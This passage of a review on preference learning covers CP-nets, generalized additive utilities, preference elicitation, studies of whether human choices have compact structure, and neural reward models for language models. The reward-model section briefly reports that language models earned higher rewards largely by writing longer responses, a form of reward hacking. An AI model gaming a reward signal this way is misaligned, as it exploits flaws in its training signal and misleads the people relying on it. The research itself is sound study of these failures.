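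Two questions are not enough if wine can have two parents, because changing both may leave the preference as it was. The learner then needs a set of dinners in which every pair of attributes takes all four combinations of values. For starter, main course and dessert, four of the eight possible dinners will do:

| Starter | Main course | Dessert |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | Fish | Cake |
| Salad | Fish | Fruit |
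| Soup | Meat | Fruit |
| Salad | Meat | Cake |

For any fixed limit on the number of parents per attribute, the number of dinners the learner needs to watch grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. But without watching, the learner has to ask about every attribute, including those the person doesn't care about. With 1,000 attributes and at most one parent each, that takes at least 2,000 questions.

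### Wrong and missing answers

These counts assume that people answer every question correctly. Alanazi and colleagues also consider the case where some answers are wrong or missing and repeating the question doesn't help, because the person gives the same response every time.

If the bad answers can fall anywhere, a fairly small number can make exact learning impossible. With 16 attributes and up to two parents each, 8,192 bad answers (1.6% of all possible swaps) could cover every swap that belongs to one row of a table, leaving the learner with no reliable information about that row. If the number of parents has no limit, a single bad answer is enough to prevent exact learning.

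Bad answers are easier to correct if they are spread out. To check an answer about wine, the learner can ask the same question 15 more times, each time with one other attribute changed. At most two of those changes involve a parent, so at least 13 of the true answers match the original. A majority vote is guaranteed to be right if no more than four of the 15 answers are wrong, or if no more than ten are missing. But checking every answer this way multiplies the number of questions by about 15.

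In *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences*, Labernia, Yger and colleagues (2018) also search for parents in a way that allows for inconsistent answers. They report good results on synthetic and real data.

### Comparing options that differ in many ways

Some questions are more like real decisions than swaps are. In *Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries*, Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith let the two options differ in any number of attributes. Their algorithm first asks which value of each attribute the user generally prefers, such as red or gold for a guitar. It then asks the user to compare random pairs of options and looks for sets of parents that fit the answers.

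They tested it on simulated users whose preferences came from random CP-nets. The table gives average results for nets with as many arrows as attributes. It covers only pairs of options for which the simulated user had a preference:

| Attributes | Answers required per attribute | Learned net agreed | Disagreed | Gave no ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| 8 | 10 | 77% | 3% | 20% |
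| 12 | 10 | 65% | 2% | 34% |
| 12 | 20 | 42% | 1% | 58% |

The learned nets rarely contradicted the user, but with more attributes they left many pairs unranked, partly because the tests used a quick check that misses some preferences a CP-net implies. Requiring more answers sometimes made the results worse, which Guerin and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Between 8 and 14 answers per attribute often worked best.

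These results are much weaker than the guarantees for chosen swaps, partly because the options in a random pair can differ in many attributes.

### Questions about utilities

For GAI utilities, researchers have mostly used questions to fill in the tables rather than to find the groups. Braziunas and Boutilier tested their local questions on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible configurations. The utility had 378 numbers to learn, spread across 13 groups of at most five attributes each. A program chose each yes-or-no question by how much the answer was likely to improve its recommendation. After 50 questions to simulated users, the loss from imperfect recommendations had fallen by at least half. Asking 100 random questions reduced it by at most 20%.

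Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, use the same problem to test a method that needs no prior probabilities. The method recommends the car with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most utility the user could lose, given the answers so far, by having that car instead of another. Most of the strategies they tried reduced maximum regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. The exception used only simple comparisons between partial options, without gambles, though these comparisons were still very effective for about the first ten questions.

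A recommendation can therefore be good long before the utility function is complete. But both papers assume the groups are known, and list finding them through questions as future work.

Halving might help with that task too. Suppose a diner would pay 2 euros extra for white wine with dinner A and 5 euros extra with dinner B. At least one of the attributes that differ between the dinners must then interact with wine, and the restaurant could find one by asking about mixtures of the two dinners. Prices would also fix the scale, but the resulting structure would describe what the diner will pay, and it may differ from a structure based on gambles or errors. If two interactions cancelled out, the diner could give the same price for wine with both dinners, and the restaurant would miss both interactions.

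### Language models that ask or answer

People can also describe interactions in their own words. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies how universities allocate places on courses. Some business schools give students a form where they can mark pairs of courses as more or less valuable together. In an earlier lab experiment by Budish and Kessler, students made little use of such features and sometimes made mistakes.

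Soumalias and colleagues keep the form but let each student add one paragraph in their own words. The student might say that two courses complement each other, or that two others cover the same material. A language model reads the paragraph and compares sets of courses on the student's behalf. Another program uses these comparisons to improve its estimate of the student's utility function.

In simulations, this raised the value of students' courses by 19.3% compared with the form alone. An existing method that asks each student to make 20 comparisons raised it by 14.2%. All the language models tested answered more than 71% of comparisons correctly, so they are about as reliable as the diner who picks white wine with fish 73% of the time. The training method allows for such errors.

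However, the students were simulated too. A language model wrote each paragraph from a complete list of the student's utilities, including which courses went well together. Real students may not think to mention an interaction between courses, and if they don't, even a better language model couldn't recover it from the text.

Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, train a model to ask the questions. They start with a full description of someone's taste in films and remove one piece at a time, from the most specific to the most general. The model learns to ask the question that would restore each missing piece, so it asks about broad topics such as genre before details such as directors and special effects.

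The model asked a simulated user up to ten questions, and the researchers then compared the recovered description with the original using two standard measures of wording overlap, ROUGE and BLEU. With training, the ROUGE score rose from 0.4 to 0.68, and the BLEU score, which had been 0.28, reached 0.49. But the descriptions are mostly lists of likes and dislikes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could discover that someone likes silly humour only in certain kinds of film.

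### What asking costs

Bigot and colleagues suggest that a session with a customer should typically last no more than 20 minutes. At ten seconds each, the 92 questions for 16 attributes would take about 15 minutes. If 15 checks, also at ten seconds each, replaced each answer, they would take nearly four hours.

Hypothetical answers may also differ from real choices. A diner who says "red with meat" doesn't have to pay for the wine or drink it, and may say what sounds right. People often say they would pay more for something than they actually pay when the money is real. Almost all the experiments in this section used simulated users, who answer from a fixed set of preferences and so never show this difference.

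Some questions may have no stable answer. Halving creates mixtures that no restaurant would serve, such as a children's menu with oysters and a wedding cake. A diner who has never considered such a meal may make up a preference on the spot, and the wording or order of the questions may affect it. Braziunas and Boutilier say that studying such effects will require experiments with real people.

They also cite research showing that people can meaningfully compare options with no more than five or six attributes. This limit matters even for a swap, where only one attribute differs, because the diner has to take the other attributes into account to reveal a dependency. Someone who reads past a list of 15 and just picks a favourite wine will appear to have no dependencies.

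A restaurant can avoid hypothetical questions by varying what it serves. It could serve only meat on randomly chosen evenings and only fish on others, let diners choose their wine, and compare the orders. But each diner would make only one wine choice per evening, and some would have to eat a meal they didn't want.

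## Do people's preferences have a compact structure?

In several large experiments, simple additive models predict people's choices almost as well as very flexible ones. Missing the interactions between attributes changes their average accuracy little, but some of these interactions reverse the answer to a whole class of questions. Other errors occur because people's choices also change with the other options on the menu and sometimes from one day to the next.

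### How to measure missing structure

One way to test for structure is to fit a compact model and a very flexible one, such as a neural network, to the same choices and compare their predictions on new choices. If the flexible model predicts better, the gap estimates how much structure the compact model lacks.

Suppose the first diner, who prefers white wine with fish and red with meat, faces each of the twelve possible swaps equally often. Under the logit choice model, the best possible predictions are right 73% of the time. The best additive utility is right 65% of the time, because it can only guess which wine the diner will pick. The diner's other interaction doesn't add to this gap. Fish is worth more with white wine than with red, but the diner usually picks fish either way, so an additive model loses no accuracy by always predicting fish. A small gap in accuracy therefore doesn't rule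 out interactions that change only how strongly someone prefers an option.

The test also needs a lot of data. With few observed choices, a flexible model fits the noise and may predict worse than a compact model that is wrong.

### Fifteen million moral dilemmas

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) applies this test to 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, an empty car has to kill one of two groups of pedestrians. Each group is drawn from 20 types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog.

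The simplest additive model gives each type a utility, adds up the utilities in each group and applies the logit choice model. A larger additive version also subtracts one penalty if saving a group means swerving and another if the group is crossing illegally. This version has 22 parameters, while the neural network has over 3,000.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
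| Character utilities only | 71.9% |
| Utilities and penalties | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts between groups, such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations of contrasts, signals and swerving | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

Adding the two penalties to the character utilities improved accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, and all later additions together improved it by another 1.2. Since guessing is right half the time, the additive model with penalties achieves about 96% of the network's improvement over guessing. The network may have missed some structure too. The last row is an upper limit on accuracy, because it uses the same answers to make the predictions and to test them. The additive model's true shortfall is therefore between 1.2 and 4.8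 points.

Finding the missing interactions was harder than measuring the gap, because there are more than 11,000 possible three-way interactions. The dilemmas where the additive model's predictions are furthest from the data are an unreliable guide, since many of these differences are noise. In the dilemma with the largest difference, 99.4% of 649 people chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats, but only between 11% and 26% did so in 44 very similar dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for where the additive model's predictions differed most from those of the network, which had learned from all the dilemmas together and was less affected by oddities in any one of them.

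This comparison revealed a serious error in the additive model. Suppose the car is heading for a human who is crossing illegally, and can swerve to hit an animal that is crossing legally. The model adds the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and the total can outweigh the difference in utility between the human and the animal. In one such dilemma, the model predicted that 70% of people would choose to kill the human, but only 30% of 2,541 people did. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals, and then found that they needed an exception for criminals.

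Another interaction appears when the same person is added to both groups. When people choose between saving an old woman and a girl who is crossing illegally, adding a woman to both sides makes them less willing to save the girl's side, perhaps because they blame the adult with her. In an additive model, adding the same person to both sides can't affect the choice.

Agrawal and colleagues preregistered their predictions and tested these findings in new experiments. When choosing between a human and a dog, people saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans. The results for children were slightly less clear. Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, but so was one of the eight comparisons where they had predicted no difference.

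All of these results describe a population. Each participant in the follow-up experiments saw only four or six of the 24 dilemmas, so some interactions could come from pooling people with different values, just as the restaurant's records pooled diners who like fish and white wine with diners who like meat and red wine.

### Choices between gambles

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compared increasingly flexible models on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in any earlier dataset.

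The classic theory, expected utility, gives a gamble with payoffs xᵢ and probabilities pᵢ the value

V = u(x₁)p₁ + u(x₂)p₂ + …

Expected utility is a GAI utility that groups each payoff with its probability. Prospect theory keeps these groups but replaces each probability with a subjective weight. Peterson and colleagues used neural networks to learn the best functions for each theory. They then removed the grouping restriction, and finally let the value of each gamble depend on the other gamble in the pair.

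| Model | Agreement with the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned utility function | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, with learned functions | 82.3% |
| Network that sees both gambles together | 84.8% |
| Mixture of simple theories | 84.2% |

The largest improvement came from processing both gambles together in the network. Larger groups of attributes can't produce this improvement, because even an unrestricted utility function gives a gamble the same value whatever the alternative is.

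The mixture in the last row is a much simpler model that recovers most of the improvement. It has two utility functions, one of which gives extra weight to losses, and two ways of weighting probabilities. How it combines them depends on both gambles. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model instead predicts a fixed chance that people will pick the worse one.

When data were as limited as in earlier experiments, theories designed by researchers tended to predict better than the networks. Peterson and colleagues suggest that limited data may have kept psychological theories simple. If so, the success of compact models in small experiments is weak evidence that preferences have a compact structure.

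### Rules for choosing a patient

People often simplify a decision before making it. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers interviewed people about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some gave each patient points, while others relied on the most prominent feature.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to learn such rules from choices. They start from five axioms about the probability of choosing one option over another:

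1. The order in which the options appear makes no difference.
2. The probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C.
3. For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another option that gives exactly that probability.
4. The effects of changing two features separately determine the effect of changing both.
5. A weaker version of the fourth axiom requires this only for features outside a chosen set of "condition" features.

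If the first four hold and the probabilities in the second combine smoothly, the choice probability has the form

P(choose x over y) = σ( [h₁(x₁) − h₁(y₁)] + [h₂(x₂) − h₂(y₂)] + … )

Each hᵢ is an "editing rule" that turns a feature into a score, and σ is an S-shaped function. If σ is the logistic function, this is an additive utility with logit choice. Under the weaker fifth axiom, the editing rule for one feature can depend on the condition features. If there is one condition feature, the result is a GAI utility in which each group pairs that feature with one other. The third axiom requires infinitely many options, so it can't hold exactly for patients described by a few whole numbers.

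Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 55 people, using choices about who should get a kidney that Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had collected for *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They also simulated five people who followed known rules, such as giving a point to any patient who had waited more than six years.

| Model | Study One, 4 features | Study Two, 5 features | Simulated people |
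|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Model with editing rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The editing rules improved predictions for the simulated people but hardly at all for the real ones. For real people, a weighted sum of the features predicted choices at least as well as a neural network, although a network may need more choices than one person can provide.

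The fitted rules still suggest some structure. For one participant, the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no children to support, which is an interaction. The same participant treated one child as nearly equivalent to two, but an additive utility can capture that without an interaction by giving the two values similar scores. The model predicted this person's choices with 78% accuracy, compared with 76% for logistic regression. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeated tests, so the interaction may not be real.

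### When is it acceptable to cut in line?

A CP-net can also describe moral judgements. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) asked people whether it was acceptable for someone to skip the queue in 25 situations at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. Participants also estimated the consequences, such as how the delay would affect the people waiting and what would happen if everyone did the same.

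Awad and colleagues extended the CP-net with variables for the situation and for these estimates. In the simpler of their two versions, each estimate counts as a vote for or against letting the person cut in, and the majority wins. This version predicted 78.7% of judgements correctly, the same as XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. A random forest predicted 76.5% correctly.

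Although a majority vote is a simple rule, the model behind it has several hundred entries, because it uses a separate table for each estimate in each of the 25 situations. The researchers also chose which variables to connect using all the data, including the judgements they later used for testing, and left the competing methods at their default settings. The results suggest that people weigh consequences when they judge queue-jumping. They are weaker evidence about which features of a situation interact, because each situation had its own reason for cutting in and the model treats every reason as a separate value.

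### When the menu changes the choice

Suppose 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. When a third option is added, the London trip without coffee, 40% choose London with coffee. Under the logit choice model, a new option can only lower the share of each existing option, so no utility function can explain this increase, however many interactions between attributes it includes.

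This example, with invented figures, comes from De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, a 2024 conference paper. Researchers have observed the same effect in both groups and individuals. Some have concluded that people have no stable preferences, but De Peuter and colleagues build on a theory in which they do:

1. A person has a fixed utility for each option but can estimate it only roughly.
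2. The person also compares the options one attribute at a time, and sometimes makes mistakes.
3. The person combines both kinds of evidence and chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

London with coffee is clearly better than London without it. This comparison is evidence that London with coffee is a good option, and no similar comparison favors Paris.

Calculating choice probabilities from this theory is too slow for learning, because it requires averaging over every rough estimate and mistaken comparison the person might make. So De Peuter and colleagues trained one neural network to approximate the third step and another to predict the final choice. They could then search for the utilities that best explained real choices.

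A version of this model that also let the menu shift each attribute's weight predicted choices best on three of four datasets. On the fourth, which was about cars, the best model was the context logit, which is simpler and only shifts the weights.

One dataset allowed a more direct check on the utilities. People had compared pairs of voting districts by how compact their shapes looked, and small groups had separately ranked six larger sets of districts. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones:

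| Model | Prediction error on choices (lower is better) | Agreement with separate rankings (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 3,432 | 0.162 |
| Context logit | 3,305 | 0.286 |
| De Peuter and colleagues' model | 3,371 | 0.622 |
| The same model with shifting weights | 3,276 | 0.525 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.162 means that 58% of pairs are in the same order, and 0.622 means 81%. The context logit predicted choices better than De Peuter and colleagues' basic model, but its utilities matched the rankings much less well. (For the rankings, the researchers refitted the models with an extra penalty, so the two columns don't come from exactly the same fits.)

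All the utilities in these comparisons were linear, with no interactions between attributes. The improvement in agreement came entirely from a better account of how people choose.

### Asking the same question again

Boerstler and colleagues asked people the same questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In Study Two, people departed from their own usual answer 1% of the time or less when nearly everyone agreed on the patient, but 12% to 14% of the time for three controversial pairs.

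These changes were probably not misclicks. In Study Two, people were asked to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. The logit choice model predicts this pattern if most people see controversial patients as nearly tied.

Inconsistency also limits how accurate any model can be. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, even a perfect model will be wrong the other 14%. The 90% accuracy of the kidney models may therefore be close to the maximum, which would leave little room for undiscovered interactions. But nobody measured how consistent people were on most of the other questions, so the exact limit is unknown.

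*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons. Patients were now described by eight features. On average, people changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the sessions got further apart (correlation −0.12). People who often changed their answers tended to have models that changed too. Part of that link is probably a statistical artefact, because two models fitted to 60 noisy answers each will differ even if the person's preferences stay the same.

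The consistent participants, by contrast, started with fairly simple models and relied on even fewer features in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been getting tired and ignoring information they would otherwise have considered, or that they may have been working out what mattered to them. Their choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

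### Compact preferences or compact shortcuts?

This evidence may mean that people have fairly compact preferences but express them imperfectly. The best support is that De Peuter and colleagues' utilities agree with the separate rankings. The kidney studies also fit this reading, since weighted sums predict well and people mostly change their minds about close calls. But judging the shape of a voting district is more like estimating a length than deciding what one values, and the comparison with the rankings used only six sets of them.

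On the other reading, what is compact is the shortcut that people use to answer the question. A shortcut can be simple even if no ranking of the options lies behind it. Suppose someone picks whichever patient is better on more features:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waiting | Weekly hours able to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 1 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 30 |

Suppose a person compares options on three features and picks whichever is better on more of them. If A beats B on two features, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, no utility function fits the person's choices, even though the rule takes one sentence to describe. An additive model might still predict most of the person's other choices, and an analyst could mistake its weights for the person's values.

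The interviews about kidney patients somewhat support this reading. Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while they were reasoning about it. Two of them changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. These people are hard to describe as having a fixed structure that they merely expressed with errors.

The readings predict different results when the task changes. If preferences are compact, the same attributes should matter, and the same ones should interact, whether a person has ten seconds or ten minutes, and whether they compare two patients or rank twenty. If the compactness comes from shortcuts, the structure should change with the time available and the question format. None of these experiments varied time and format for the same people.

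They also described each patient with just four to eight features. The researchers had already left out everything else, so the results can't show whether people would ignore most features of a real case. Even with these short lists, an analyst who used only the later sessions of the consistent participants would get a more compact model. If those participants were tired, that model would leave out things they care about.

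## Do neural reward models remove the need to find the structure?

Neural reward models largely remove the need to find the structure when the goal is to predict choices. Developers of language models train neural networks to score responses without first listing attributes or working out which ones interact. But a network can predict most choices well by relying on features that people don't care about. Attempts to extract a compact description of what people prefer have mostly produced lists of weighted features that leave out the interactions.

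### How a reward model learns

A *reward model* is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers use it as a stand-in for people's judgement when they train language models. To train the reward model, they show people a prompt with two responses and record which one each person picks. They adjust the network to make these choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward as the utility.

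The network usually starts out as an ordinary language model, which has already learned from a huge amount of text. Developers add a final layer that outputs the reward. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, write it as

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

where the φs are numbers that the network computes from the text and the ws are their weights. There are 2,048 φs in Gemma-2B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models.

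This formula looks like an additive utility, but nobody chose what the φs represent, and a single φ may combine several attributes. Suppose one φ is high when the wine suits the main course and low when it doesn't. The first diner's utility is then a weighted sum of three numbers, one each for the main course, the match between main course and wine, and the dessert. The dependency between wine and main course still exists, but it is hidden in how the network computes the φs.

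If developers leave the φs unchanged and fit only the weights, the log-likelihood is concave, as it is for an additive utility. Usually they also adjust the rest of the network by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the fit. The log-likelihood is then no longer concave, so training may stop at a solution that isn't the best. But training doesn't require choosing which attributes belong in a group, so there is no search through graphs or groups.

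### Why this often works

Pretraining supplies many useful features before any training on preference data. Luo and colleagues took Gemma-2-9B, a language model not trained as a reward model, left its φs unchanged and fitted only the weights. The resulting reward model picked the better response in 76% of comparisons on RewardBench, a standard test. The same method reached about 87% with a version of Llama-3-8B already trained as a reward model.

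The artificial preferences in the hardness proofs may also be rare in practice. In the Moral Machine data, three-way combinations of features hardly improved predictions. People have written a great deal about which wines go with fish, so a language model has probably learned about that combination before it sees any diner's choices.

Accuracy is lower when people disagree about what makes a good response. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues trained reward models on Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values and personal advice. A model with 3 billion parameters correctly predicted 68.6% of held-out choices, and one with 8 billion predicted 68.7%. These accuracies may be close to the limit set by people's disagreement and inconsistency, but both models could also be missing the same structure.

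### Where gradient descent runs into trouble

A problem that is hard for every algorithm is also hard for gradient descent. Finding a parity over a few options among thousands from noisy choices is probably such a problem. Early in training, giving slightly more weight to any one option or pair doesn't improve the fit on average, so the gradient barely indicates how to change the weights. Pretraining helps only if the network already has a feature for the right combination.

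A more common problem is that a network relies on features that merely accompany what people value. If thorough answers tend to be long, a network can predict many choices from length alone. It will then give a high reward to a long answer that says little. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) cites several studies in which language models earned higher rewards largely by writing longer responses.

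### When do choices show what people value?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the theory of causal inference to work out when recorded choices would show how people would react to a changed response. They treat each prompt and pair of responses like a treatment in a medical trial, and the person's choice as the outcome. Three assumptions are enough:

1. *Consistency*: the recorded choice is the one this person would make if shown this prompt and these responses.
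2. *Unconfoundedness*: the kind of person who judges a comparison doesn't depend on what is in it.
3. *Positivity*: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

No dataset comes close to covering every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace the third assumption with two others. *Latent sufficiency* means that a set of underlying features, such as accuracy and tone, fully determines the reward. *Latent positivity* means that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing.

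Unconfoundedness often fails because people tend to judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions and prefer more technical answers. A network trained on their choices might predict that everyone wants technical answers to specialised questions.

Features of the prompt affect which response is preferred only if they interact with features of the response. If a prompt feature adds the same amount to the reward of both responses, it cancels out when they are compared. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use conciseness as an example of an interaction, since the best summary is more concise than the best piece of creative writing. They don't test whether reward models learn this interaction.

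Their first experiment shows how correlated features can mislead a network even without interactions. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each response has scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated choices from a known reward, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and hid the scores from the network. Each training set had 15,000 comparisons, with a different correlation between the two score differences:

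| Correlation in training data | Expected share of conflicting pairs | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

In a conflicting pair, one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. Only these pairs show how much one feature matters relative to the other. If the differences in the two scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, conflicting pairs make up ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π of all pairs. The second column lists this share.

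An ordinary test would hardly reveal the problem, because accuracy falls by less than two points on similar pairs but by almost seven on conflicting pairs. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to what developers would get without adjusting the data. More data should help, since even the last training set contains some conflicting pairs.

### When two things always occur together

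The second experiment involves an interaction between a person's aim and the features of a response. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some people judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and this aim determines which features count. The two groups also wrote different prompts, and those testing for harmlessness often tried to provoke harmful replies.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the type of prompt matched the person's aim in the training data. For mismatched comparisons, they used artificial labels from earlier work. They told the networks each person's aim and compared three designs:

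- The basic network takes the aim as one more input.
- The two-headed network computes features from the text alone, and then uses a separate final part for each aim.
- The adversarial network has the same two heads, but training also discourages features from which a second network could guess the aim.

The table gives accuracy on mismatched test comparisons:

| Matched share of training data | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
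|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The two-headed design is built so that a text's features don't depend on who is judging it. This improved accuracy when the training data included some mismatched comparisons, so even a neural network can benefit from being given part of the structure. In the last row, where aim and prompt type always occurred together, no design did much better than guessing. The same three networks scored between 64% and 68% on matched comparisons, so testing only on those would have missed the failure.

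Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting swaps, which are pairs of responses that differ in just one feature, and suggest asking people to explain their choices. Both proposals resemble the questions that designers of CP-net learners ask users, except that someone first has to identify the features and write responses that change only one of them.

### Searching for a network's mistakes

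Developers can also train language models to find comparisons that a preference model gets wrong. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) does this with an *ensemble* of five networks, trained on separate parts of UltraFeedback, that directly estimate how likely people are to prefer one response to another. When the five estimates differ widely, their average is more likely to be wrong. Developers can measure this difference without labeling any comparisons.

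A separate language model, called the oracle, labelled all the comparisons in place of people. On new prompts, the ensemble agreed with the oracle 92.0% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where its members differed least, and 59.4% on the tenth where they differed most. Its overall error rate was 24.3%.

Formenti and colleagues then trained two language models to play a game. The first writes a response meant to keep the ensemble's disagreement low. The second reads it and writes an alternative meant to make the disagreement as high as possible. The researchers flagged a comparison if its disagreement was high enough to place it in the top tenth of comparisons from untrained models.

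| | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged comparisons | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Flagged comparisons that were errors, as a share of all comparisons | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| The same, counting only clear preferences | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| All errors, flagged or not | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the share of comparisons that were both flagged and wrong, but it didn't make errors more common overall or flags more reliable. About 30% of the trained models' flagged comparisons were errors, while the table implies roughly 44% for the untrained models. If people's time is the main constraint, labelling the untrained models' flagged comparisons would find more errors per label, although those models would have to write more responses to produce each flagged comparison.

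The method finds individual mistakes but doesn't explain them. A flagged comparison might involve an interaction the networks missed, an irrelevant feature such as length, or an unfamiliar topic. Formenti and colleagues haven't yet tested whether correcting these mistakes makes the ensemble more reliable.

### Lists of weighted features

Several groups have tried to recover a compact model from preference data. Luo and colleagues subtract the φs of each rejected response from those of the chosen one, then apply *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction becomes a scoring rule, and a new user's reward is a weighted sum of the scores from 100 of these rules.

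Some of these rules matched particular tastes. One rule correctly predicted 96% of comparisons about humour, while a single reward model trained on the same data predicted 69%. Picking the best of 100 rules after seeing the results exaggerates its accuracy, but with more than 80 comparisons per taste, the best of 100 random guessers would rarely exceed 70%.

With five examples of each taste, the weighted sum raised average accuracy from 71% to 90% for a reward model based on Gemma-2B. Weighted sums of random directions reached 85%, so most of the improvement came from adjusting weights to the user rather than from finding special directions. With the larger Llama-3-8B, the single reward model reached 84%, the new method 93% and random directions at most 88%.

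The mathematical argument for the method is weak. Luo and colleagues first shift the differences so that their average is zero, but the best Bradley-Terry fit to such data gives every direction a weight of zero. The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

The researchers didn't examine what each of the thousands of directions means, but they found that the weights for storytelling and humour were strongly correlated (0.87), while those for scientific rigour and storytelling were negatively correlated (−0.35). These correlations show which tastes rely on similar directions, but not whether a person's preference for humour depends on whether the text is a story.

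Movva and colleagues produce a list that people can read:

1. Turn each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns 32 features and describes each difference using about four of them.
3. Have a language model describe each feature in words, and check the description against 300 other pairs.
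4. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, allowing for length.

They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
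| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of abstract advice | +17 points |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 points |

The 32 features predicted choices with a score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model scored 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of its improvement over guessing. The features also matched 60% of the reasons people gave for their choices, compared with 33% for randomly selected inactive features.

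The list is useful in practice. Many LMArena users preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest. This raised the reward model's accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%.

Principal components were much harder to describe in words than the autoencoder's features. With the same embeddings, an average of only 4.9 of 32 components had descriptions that passed the check, compared with 19.6 features. Luo and colleagues used different embeddings, but their directions may be hard to interpret for the same reason.

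In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) use a language model to propose written principles that explain individual choices, then group and test those principles. Movva and colleagues compared this method with the autoencoder on five datasets and found that 28 of its 50 principles helped predict choices, against 43 of the autoencoder's 50 features. The principles tended to be more general than the features, such as answering directly and with specifics.

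### What the lists leave out

Movva and colleagues' regression has one weight per feature and no terms for combinations. The weight for sustainability was negative, but a general dislike of the topic seems unlikely, since three quarters of the participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. People apparently disliked hearing about it when they had asked about something else, which is an interaction between prompt and response that a single weight can't represent.

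Preferences also differ between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Perhaps people like jokes only in certain conversations, or perhaps each dataset reflects different people's preferences. Listing the preferences in each dataset separately can't show which explanation is right.

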